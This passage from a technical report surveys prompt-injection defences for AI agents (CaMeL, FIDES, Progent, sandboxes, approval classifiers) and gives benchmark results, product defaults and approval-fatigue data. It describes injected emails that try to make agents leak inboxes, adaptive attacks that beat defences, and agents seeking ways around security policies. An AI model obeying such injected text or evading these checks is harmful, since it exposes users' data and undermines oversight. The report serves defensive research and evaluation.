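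CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, implements this pattern as a program. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that the planning model translates the user's request into Python-like code, which a restricted interpreter runs. The interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether a tool may receive it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that CaMeL treats tool output as untrusted data, which cannot change the program's steps.

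Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the latest email from alice@example.com and reply to her. Somewhere in the email is a sentence telling the agent to send the user's other emails to a stranger. Suppose also that sending email follows the rule CaMeL uses for payments, which Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, summarize. The recipient must come from the user alone, and the recipient must be allowed to see everything the tool receives. CaMeL would then handle the task roughly as follows:

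1. The planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model write a summary and a reply, sends the reply to Alice and shows the user the summary.
2. The interpreter fetches the email, stores it in a variable, and records that it is untrusted and that Alice and the user may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the two texts. It may fall for the injected sentence, but without tools it can only change the wording. Both texts inherit the email's restrictions.
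4. Before sending the reply, the interpreter checks the rule. The address came from the user, and Alice may read a text based on her own email, so the reply goes out.

The stranger gets nothing, because no step in the program reads other emails or writes to anyone but Alice. The rule adds protection if the program is badly written. If the program took the recipient's address from the text of the email, the interpreter would block the message because the address hadn't come from the user. The interpreter would also block a reply that quoted a contract Alice wasn't allowed to read.

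CaMeL does not guarantee that the summary is accurate. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that an email could still make a quarantined model return an empty summary. The rule can also block ordinary requests. If the user had said only "reply to this email", the address would have come from the mailbox, and the rule would have blocked the reply unless the developer had decided to trust the sender field.

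*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL kept attack success near zero on AgentDojo and still completed a high share of the tasks. In *ToolFence*'s tests, CaMeL was much slower than defences that use prompts or filters. The programs it generates are also longer than ordinary tool requests.

The fixed plan also causes failures unrelated to attacks. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to plot last week's sales from a billing service whose web address has changed. An ordinary agent would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed program keeps calling the old address. Fixing a failing software test is even harder for such an agent, because the result of each attempt determines what to try next.

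A fixed rule can be both too strict and too loose. CaMeL's payment rule blocks payment of a legitimate bill if the recipient's details appear only in the invoice. But the rule checks who receives the money and not how much, so if a user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, injected text could raise the amount.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

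FIDES, a Microsoft research system, lets the planning model decide its next step as it goes along and uses labels to limit which steps it may take. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES and CaMeL both implement the dual-model pattern. In FIDES every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. With the symbol ⊔ for combining,

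T ⊔ U = U, and {user, Alice} ⊔ {user, lawyer} = {user}.

A text that draws on both Alice's email and a lawyer's contract may therefore go only to the user.

FIDES also labels the planning model's conversation. If the model reads Alice's email directly, the conversation becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks tools with serious consequences, such as those that send money. To avoid this, FIDES puts the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The steps for summarizing and replying are much the same as in CaMeL.

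FIDES can do more when the next step depends on the email. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if the email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and FIDES shows that answer to the planning model. An attacker can influence the answer and might get an unwanted meeting added, but can hardly use it to send the planning model a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES. However, the researchers had labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Product developers would have to choose labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

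Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of AgentDojo's tasks and FIDES completed 50%, or 34 percentage points fewer, averaged equally over the four task groups. Costa and colleagues emphasize a more favourable comparison, in which the ordinary agent was given the same checks and completed only 42%, 8 points fewer than FIDES. That comparison shows that hiding untrusted data works better than merely blocking tools, but a company deciding whether to switch on FIDES would care more about the 34-point drop.

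The loss in task completion shrank with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Current models would probably do better still, but some of the loss is intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what FIDES is meant to prevent.

### Progent and rules for each tool

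Progent checks every tool call before it runs and blocks any that its rules don't allow. The rules specify which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. For example, a rule might let the agent send messages only to Alice. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes allowing three more tools. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old. New rules that allow anything more need approval. If they only remove permissions, for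 example by limiting Slack messages to the user's own account, Progent applies them immediately. One of the recent emails contains an injected request to send the inbox to a stranger. A rule permitting that would also need approval, which the reviewer could refuse.

In tests mostly with GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that resisted most attacks by itself, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

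To simulate a careless user, most of these tests approved every change automatically, so the solver couldn't stop anything. The low attack success rates therefore depended on the rule-writing model resisting injected text. Xiang and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the model reads whatever the tools return and an adaptive attack could target it. When a person reviewed the rules instead, attack success fell to 0%, but few users will review rules as carefully as a researcher.

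### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox limits what the agent's programs can reach, even if an injection has completely taken over the model. For example, the kernel might block access to files outside one folder, or connections to any machine not on a list. A coding agent may lose little functionality if its project and tools are all inside the sandbox, but it can't install a new package from the internet unless the sandbox allows that connection.

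A sandbox helps an email agent less, because the agent has to reach the mail server to answer Alice, and the kernel can't distinguish a reply to her from a message that leaks the inbox. Xiang and colleagues treat sandboxing as a separate, traditional technique and focus on problems it cannot solve. A sandbox's effects on security and utility are also harder to compare with those of the other defences, because neither AgentDyn nor INFUSE, the two main 2026 benchmarks discussed here, tests the same agents with and without a sandbox.

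### Tasks that change along the way

The AgentDojo benchmark suits defences that fix a plan in advance. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan, and the text the agent reads rarely contains instructions it should follow. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and every task requires the agent both to change its plan and to follow instructions in the text it reads. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the agent has to do so to finish the task.

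| Defence on AgentDyn | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (its own model) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

All rows except the last are for GPT-4o. DRIFT, a system-level defence from some of the same researchers, starts with a plan but can approve changes to it.

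CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any model tested. Its planning model writes the program before the agent has seen the checkout page, so the program can't include steps for an unexpected login. Every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan like this, so the zero reflects that limitation and doesn't measure how CaMeL would perform in everyday use. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions among more than 30 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful. It did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of the tasks, compared with 52% without a defence.

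Meta SecAlign seems to offer the best compromise, but the comparison is imperfect. The Llama model it was built on completed only 10% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 11.9% of the time. Meta SecAlign's training evidently improved its general ability to use tools, so its 55% completion rate can't be credited to the defence alone. Llama's low attack success rate may also be partly due to its limited ability to complete any task.

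Li and colleagues used older models for their main results because newer ones were probably trained on the common attack texts. The attack rates therefore don't describe current models. The losses from a fixed plan are more likely to persist, since even a perfect planner can't predict what a web page will require.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini, another older model. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks where the next step depended on what it had read. Progent reliably blocked forbidden tools but gave little protection when an attack changed only the details of a permitted action.

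### INFUSE and the move to a shell

AgentDojo and AgentDyn give the agent separate tools for email, payments and so on. Many coding agents instead have a shell, which can run almost any command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models with shell access on 40 tasks with 56 kinds of attack. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded.

They first compared simple defences on a set of tasks where attacks worked especially often, 58.2% of the time. Telling the model to follow only the user's marked request, with a reminder after every step, reduced this to 14.3%. Marking outside text, much as Spotlighting does, reduced it to 25.7%. With the reminders, Gemma 3 12B's task completion rate fell by 17 points, while GPT-4o-mini's rose by 9.

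Nguyen and colleagues then adapted CaMeL and Progent to the shell and tested each on 200 combinations of task and attack per model:

| Model | Attack success with no defence | With CaMeL-style defence | With Progent | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL-style defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
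| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither defence measurably reduced attacks on any model. The only change clearly outside the margin of error was an increase, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. That increase is hard to interpret because a spending limit had cut short many of this model's runs in the main benchmark, making the model look safer than it was.

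The model-level defence, Meta SecAlign, did reduce attack success, from 25.8% to 11.5% in the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version. However, this test used a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten Meta SecAlign 96% of the time with attacks adapted to it.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that their findings about system-level defences apply to their own shell adaptations, not to every version of CaMeL or Progent. This is especially important for CaMeL. The full system replaces the agent's usual loop with the interpreter and the quarantined model. They considered that change too large a job, so they kept only a filter that checked commands against a policy based on the user's request. The agent's own model still read the injected text, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

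Progent's rules had a different problem. They were designed for tools with named arguments, and a rule such as "send email only to Alice" has no simple equivalent for a shell command that can do several things at once. Nguyen and colleagues had to break each command into simpler actions before checking it. But repairing a program and sabotaging it can both mean editing the same file. A filter that checks only the type of action will tend to allow both or block both, which would explain why Progent prevented so many tasks from being completed and stopped so few attacks.

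The scoring may also understate the defence's benefit. A language model judged each run and counted an attack as successful if it influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The matching guide for human annotators also counts attempts that fail. An agent could therefore be scored as compromised for trying a harmful command that the filter blocked. Checking what changed on the machine would be a fairer test of a defence that blocks actions.

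INFUSE is therefore weak evidence against CaMeL's design, but good evidence that a quick adaptation can lose what made a prototype work. Similarly, ProPolice, which used stack canaries, did not work properly on 64-bit machines until its author and OpenBSD's developers had spent months repairing it. Testing the first version on those machines could have made canaries look useless. Meta SecAlign was easier to move because a developer can replace the model without changing the rest of the agent.

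Even without a defence, the results depended on the surrounding software. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 102 of 456 (22%) succeeded again. A default protection developed for one agent framework would therefore need to be tested again before being used in another.

### Fitting a defence into an existing agent

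Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 proposed defences and found that 22 could plug into an existing agent. Another 8 required changes to the prompt's structure, 4 required a different model, and 7, including CaMeL, required substantial rebuilding. Only 7 of the 41 could handle tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads without asking a person for help.

Some defences also take much longer to run. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two defences that used extra model calls to check the agent's actions took 1.9 and 3.1 times as long as an unprotected agent. Progent took 21% less time than no defence, but mainly because it refused tasks early.

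Model-level training is the easiest of these defences to make a default. It reaches everyone who uses the model, requires no work from developers, and has made agents fail few additional tasks in tests so far. It can't be the only protection for an agent with access to money or private data, because adaptive attacks still get through. A sandbox is a natural second default for coding agents because their work mostly stays within one project.

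CaMeL and FIDES make more sense as defaults in narrow products, such as an assistant that only summarizes and answers email, because the developer can foresee most plans and write suitable rules. In a general-purpose agent, either would currently block too much of what people ask for, and users would have good reason to turn it off. Progent could become a default first in agents with only a few tools, provided that a person, rather than the model that writes the rules, approves new permissions.

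Developers can also combine defences. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 4.8% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign alone and 0.3% after they added Progent. These tests also used fixed attacks, but an attacker who adapted to the defences would have to get past both the model's training and Progent's rules.

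## Checking what agent frameworks and products switch on by default

Some of these defences are already on by default. OpenAI's Codex runs its commands in a sandbox from the first session. Anthropic's Claude Code ships with its sandbox off, but since August 2026 a second model has checked its riskier actions by default on individual and team plans. Microsoft includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, but developers have to turn it on.

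### A procedure for checking a product

To find out what an ordinary user gets, install the product on a spare machine, change no settings, and record the following:

1. File access: ask the agent to read a file outside the project folder, then to change it.
2. Network access: ask it to run a command that contacts a test server, and check whether the request arrives.
3. Approval prompts: note which of these requests led to a prompt, and whether one click also approves later requests.
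4. Untrusted content: put a harmless instruction, such as one to create an empty file, into a document and ask for a summary. Note whether the agent obeys, and whether anything besides the model would have stopped it.
5. Logging: look for a record of what the agent did and who approved it.
6. Off switches: count the steps it takes to turn each protection off, and check whether an administrator can prevent that.

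One planted instruction is weak evidence of how the model would handle a real attacker, so the fourth check mainly shows what the surrounding software does. The results apply to one version, subscription plan and operating system, so the record should include all three, along with what happens when a protection can't start. For example, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if a component of Claude Code's sandbox is missing, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox.

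Reading the official documentation is quicker than testing, and the comparison below relies on it, but documentation can be wrong. Microsoft's pages conflict on what FIDES does when a developer forgets to label a tool's output. FIDES treats the output as trusted according to the announcement, but as untrusted according to the reference documentation. Trusting unlabeled output leaves a gap in protection, while treating it as untrusted may block legitimate work. Only a test on the installed version would show which rule applies.

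### Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex as of June 2026. On a user's own computer, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking. The operating system blocks its commands from writing elsewhere or connecting to the network, and Codex has to ask before going beyond those limits. Codex also keeps its configuration folder read-only, so an injected instruction can't simply loosen the settings. When Codex searches the web, it uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the chance that it reads injected text. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. Codex does not export activity logs unless the user sets this up.

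A single Codex flag, nicknamed "--yolo", turns off the sandbox and the approval prompts and switches web search to live pages. OpenAI does not let its own staff do this. Its published company configuration requires Codex to stay in the sandbox and limits web access to the index.

The cloud version of Codex runs in a container on OpenAI's machines. It has network access while it installs the packages a project needs, then goes offline and removes any stored passwords and keys before the agent starts work. Sandboxed coding agents often can't download the packages they need, and this setup largely solves that problem if someone lists the packages beforehand.

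Claude Code's sandbox is similar but optional. A user turns it on by typing "/sandbox". Shell commands can then write only to the project folder and contact only approved sites, but they can still read almost the whole computer. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude Code's built-in file tools rely on separate permission rules. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may prompt the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. On Windows, Anthropic supports the sandbox only inside a Linux environment.

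Administrators also have limited control over the sandbox. A University of Vermont guide warns that users can loosen the sandbox's limits on reading files, although they can't override an administrator's permission rule that forbids access to a path.

Claude Code used to rely mainly on asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls this Manual mode, in which Claude Code stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model decides instead of the user.

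### Agent Framework, OpenClaw and data-flow tracking

Microsoft Agent Framework is a library, so its defaults reach users only through the developers who build on it. A tool runs without approval unless the developer has marked it as requiring approval, according to *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*. In July 2026, Microsoft released a ready-made agent called the harness, which has approval handling and activity records on by default (Microsoft, 2026). File and shell access are off until the developer adds them. The approval handling mostly saves "don't ask again" answers and automatically approves calls that look safe, so it reduces prompts more than it adds protection.

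OpenAI leaves similar decisions to developers who use its API for agents. Its *Sandbox security* tells them to run the agent's code on isolated machines and allow traffic only to approved destinations.

FIDES is the clearest case of data-flow tracking reaching a product. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that Agent Framework included FIDES as an experimental feature from version 1.3.0. A developer turns it on by attaching one configuration object, but must also label data sources and specify what each sensitive tool may accept. As of June 2026, it worked only in the Python version.

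Once FIDES is on, by default it hides untrusted text from the main model, and it blocks and logs calls that break a rule. But until the developer supplies a second model to read the hidden text, the agent gets only placeholder answers about it, so an agent with only the default settings couldn't summarize an email.

Two GitHub products also include FIDES-style labels, again off by default. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental flag in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, that applies label rules to selected GitHub tools. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, adds labels to its results if the agent's software requests them. It labels files and issues from a public repository as untrusted and those from a private one as private, so the agent's software can stop a stranger's public bug report from making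 the agent leak private code.

MCP has no agreed format for such labels. Microsoft puts them in a general-purpose metadata field that software that doesn't support them can ignore, and plans to propose a standard to the MCP community. Microsoft's release notes from 13 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), still described a new FIDES option as experimental. The same release fixed several problems with how FIDES tracks labels when an agent resumes an earlier conversation.

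CaMeL's central idea is to have the model write a program before it reads any outside text. No product compared here has this among its documented protections, but the dual-model pattern behind it has shipped as part of FIDES.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps, has far fewer protections on by default. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the March version, only the model's judgement decides by default whether a tool runs. OpenClaw has a sandbox and ways to restrict commands, but the owner has to configure them.

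In the table, "absent" means that the documentation describes no such protection or rules it out. The two GitHub rows cover only data-flow tracking.

| Product | On | Optional | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer, June 2026 | File and network sandbox; approval to go beyond it; indexed web search | Reviewer model for approvals; log export | Data-flow tracking |
| Codex in the cloud, June 2026 | Isolated container; no internet while the agent works | Internet access, in full or for listed sites | Data-flow tracking |
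| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans, August 2026 | Classifier for riskier actions; scan of incoming text | Sandbox; manual approval | Data-flow tracking; sandbox on Windows itself |
| Agent Framework harness, July 2026 | Approval handling; activity records | FIDES; file and shell tools | FIDES outside Python |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, 2026 | – | FIDES rules for selected GitHub tools | FIDES rules for other tools |
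| GitHub's MCP server, 2026 | – | FIDES labels on results | Enforcement, which the agent's software must do |
| OpenClaw, March 2026 | – | Sandbox; command restrictions; login | Separation of trusted and untrusted text |

Defaults in these products change quickly. In early November 2026, for example, the .NET version of Agent Framework began requiring developers to list every host that certain workflows may contact. An empty list now blocks all requests. Microsoft marked this as a breaking change because existing workflows stop working until developers write the list.

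### Approval fatigue

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user sometimes says no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. If three of 100 prompts were dangerous, a user who refused only those three would also have approved 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some things. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

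An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts, but the decline over the session is what one would expect if people stop reading them.

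Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports these figures for Claude Code in mid-2026:

- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.
- 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.
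- 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

If real users refused dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did, and prompts appeared in only 75% of sessions, the prompts would have stopped about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). The true figure could be lower, because the permissive rules also suppress some prompts in the sessions where others appear. Manual approval was on by default in Claude Code, but it probably stopped only a very small share of dangerous actions.

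Unlike the Microsoft Word users in Spool's study, many of these users changed their settings, probably because approval prompts can interrupt them dozens of times a day.

OpenClaw's users also had trouble with approvals. Zhang and colleagues cite one who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on them and went back to an earlier version. Another clicked "always allow" for a command that only prints the user's name, and OpenClaw then allowed the whole shell, so every later command could run without approval.

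Codex's default avoids some of this by prompting the developer only when the agent tries to leave the sandbox. A developer who sees three prompts in an afternoon is more likely to read them than one who sees eighty. Codex also has separate settings for the sandbox and the prompts, so the sandbox still limits the agent if the developer turns the prompts off.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

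Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as an optional preview on 24 March, as a way to stop asking users for permission. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July and the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, though users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to turn it on, but Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans.

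The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text injected there can't directly influence it. A separate scan checks that material for injections and adds a warning for the agent. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

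In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed six that they refused. But those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every prompt.

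Data from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode at the time, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

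For prompt injection specifically, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each:

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reviewer model on | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so it had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's optional reviewer made a larger difference, preventing about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test did not include the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to either classifier, so the 0% result probably wouldn't hold against an adaptive attack.

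The classifier appears to interfere little with useful work. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and the agent could usually find another way. The classifier uses some extra computation, but a week before changing the default, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for it.

### Independent surveys

Most of the usage figures above come from a vendor, but Zhang and colleagues provide an independent count for OpenClaw. On 27 April 2026 they collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through GitHub's public index, which came to 104 files from 88 projects. After removing duplicates and files they couldn't read automatically, they had 82 files.

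| Setting | Files with it on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0 of 82 | 0% |
| Restrictions on commands | 3 of 82 | 3.7% |
| Login required to reach the agent | 51 of 82 | 62.2% |

Many of these people had thought about security, since most required a login. A login keeps strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which arrives in the messages and pages that a logged-in agent reads.

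The survey is good evidence that few people use OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, but it can't show that nobody does. If the 82 files were a random sample of all OpenClaw installations, finding no sandbox use in them would mean that at most about 4% of installations used it, with 95% confidence. But they are far from a random sample of the more than 40,000 active installations. People who publish their settings may differ from those who don't, and nearly half of the 104 files were templates for others to copy. Zhang and colleagues identified only 14 as active deployments. A configuration file also doesn't show whether the owner runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine.

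For most other agents, outsiders can't find out even this much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. It found no public information for 17% of all items and 56% of the safety items (135 of 240). Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the model inside it.

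Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so an agent may have a protection that the index leaves blank because the developer never described it. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also predates auto mode and the release of FIDES in Agent Framework. But customers comparing products have to work from the same public documents, which contain no answer for more than half of the safety items.

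### Dates so far

The same four dates used for exploit mitigations can be applied to agent defences, though several are still missing:

| Defence | Prototype | Available | Default | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around a coding agent | by Apr 2025, Codex | by Apr 2025, Codex | by June 2026, Codex | no count |
| Classifier that approves actions | Mar 2026, auto mode preview | Mar 2026, Claude Code | Aug 2026, Claude Code | no count |
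| FIDES | 2025, Costa and colleagues | May 2026, Agent Framework | not yet | not yet |
| CaMeL | 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues | none found in the products above | not yet | not yet |

The sandbox became a default no later than the date given, and possibly earlier. Codex was already blocking outbound connections in some setups by April 2025, so its lag may be close to zero. Codex and Claude Code both build their sandboxes on mechanisms that macOS and Linux already had, such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap, so the companies had to decide what an agent may reach but didn't have to invent a way to enforce those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* also offers the company's sandbox code to other developers for use in their own agents.

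Auto mode took 143 days to go from public preview to default, compared with 240 days for page-table isolation in Linux. The difference is partly due to where each count starts. The Linux count starts with KAISER, a research prototype from outside the kernel project, while auto mode's starts with a version that Anthropic had already built into its own product. Filters that screen an agent's text are older than auto mode, and Nasr and colleagues were already breaking them in 2025. Counting from those filters would give a lag of most of a year or more.

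Model-level training has no comparable dates, because vendors add it gradually with each new model.

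## Which obstacles carry over to AI agents, and which do not

Anthropic made auto mode a default in less than five months, partly because it controls both the model and the program around it. Canaries had to wait for GCC's developers, and memory tagging had to wait for new processors. Agent defences mostly avoid those delays, but they face other obstacles that were rare for mitigations against software exploits. The main one is that they can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks.

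| Obstacle | Compared with exploit mitigations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Weaker for fixed rules, similar for checks by a second model | Models are slow, so a quick check adds little |
| Utility cost | Stronger | Many defences block tasks that users want done |
| Compatibility | Weaker for sandboxes, stronger for data-flow tracking | Agents need some of the instructions they find in outside text |
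| Upstreaming | Weaker within one company's product, similar for shared standards | One company can decide alone |
| Hardware | Weaker | Existing processors are enough |
| Champions | Similar | Someone has to retest the defence with every new model |
| Coverage | Weaker across users, stronger across actions | Updates reach everyone, but agents have many ways to act |

These ratings are judgements drawn from the cases described so far, not measurements.

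### Overhead and lost tasks

An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model. If the model takes five seconds to choose an action, a rule check that takes a hundredth of a second adds 0.2%, far below the 5 to 10% overhead that limited the adoption of exploit mitigations. A second model that takes two seconds to review the action adds 40%. Some users will accept that delay if the alternative is an approval prompt, which takes longer.

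Lost tasks are a bigger problem. A program compiled with stack canaries does the same work slightly more slowly, but an agent protected by FIDES or CaMeL refuses or fails some tasks, and the user notices at once.

Even at a low error rate, wrongful blocks add up over a long task. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If that rate applied independently to every action, a task of 50 actions would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996^50), and a task of 200 actions would have a 55% chance. Most blocks don't end the task, because the agent can usually find another way. But as agents work longer without help, a defence needs a lower error rate to remain tolerable.

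People who find a protection annoying also tend to remove more of it than they need to. Ruohonen cites a study in which developers created vulnerabilities by disabling security measures. Some Claude Code users did much the same when they wanted to avoid a few permission prompts and allowed every shell command.

### Tools from many parties

Exploit mitigations mostly broke programs that did something unusual, such as running data as code. Developers could exempt those programs until someone fixed them. Defences for agents often have to restrict normal behaviour. For example, a model has to follow some outside text because it learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which another company may have written.

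Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. Browsers manage the risk by checking where each script came from and limiting what it can reach, and the site's owner chooses which scripts to include. An agent usually has no reliable record of who wrote a sentence. It also comes across new instructions as it works, because the user's request left things out.

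Agents are easier to protect in one respect. When a protection blocks a C program, the program usually crashes, whereas an agent receives an error message and can try something else. Strict settings therefore cause fewer complete failures. But Christodorescu and colleagues warn that agents may also look for ways around a security policy to finish a task.

### Shipping a defence

A few companies run the most widely used models on their own servers. They can change the model or the surrounding program for everyone in an ordinary update, without anyone outside the company having to accept a patch. This is the best reason to expect faster adoption than in the past.

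AI also writes most of the code at the leading labs, which speeds up turning a prototype into a product, though probably by less than it seems. An intern wrote the first StackGuard in a few days, and the following years went into portability, review and agreement among developers. AI can take over some of the testing and review, but people still have to decide which tasks they will give up for the protection.

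Companies still have to agree on anything they share. Microsoft can add FIDES labels to its own tools, but other companies' tools will carry them only if the MCP community adopts a common format. Models that people download and run themselves are also harder to protect. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. A downloaded model may lose its resistance to injected text just as easily when a developer retrains it for another purpose.

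Hardware is a minor obstacle for AI agents. Sandboxes use features that operating systems already have, and the other defences are software. Agents still lack a model with a built-in equivalent of non-executable memory. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest finding the part of a trained model that handles a sensitive operation and discarding its output whenever a policy forbids the operation. This is still a research idea, but if it worked, a vendor could put it into its next model within months, whereas a new processor feature spreads only as people replace their devices.

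### Two kinds of coverage

Router makers were still shipping programs without canaries two decades after StackGuard, partly because they used old build tools. A company that hosts its own agent has no such backlog. But outsiders find the result harder to check, because they can't unpack an agent that runs on the company's servers the way Yu and colleagues unpacked router software to count the canaries.

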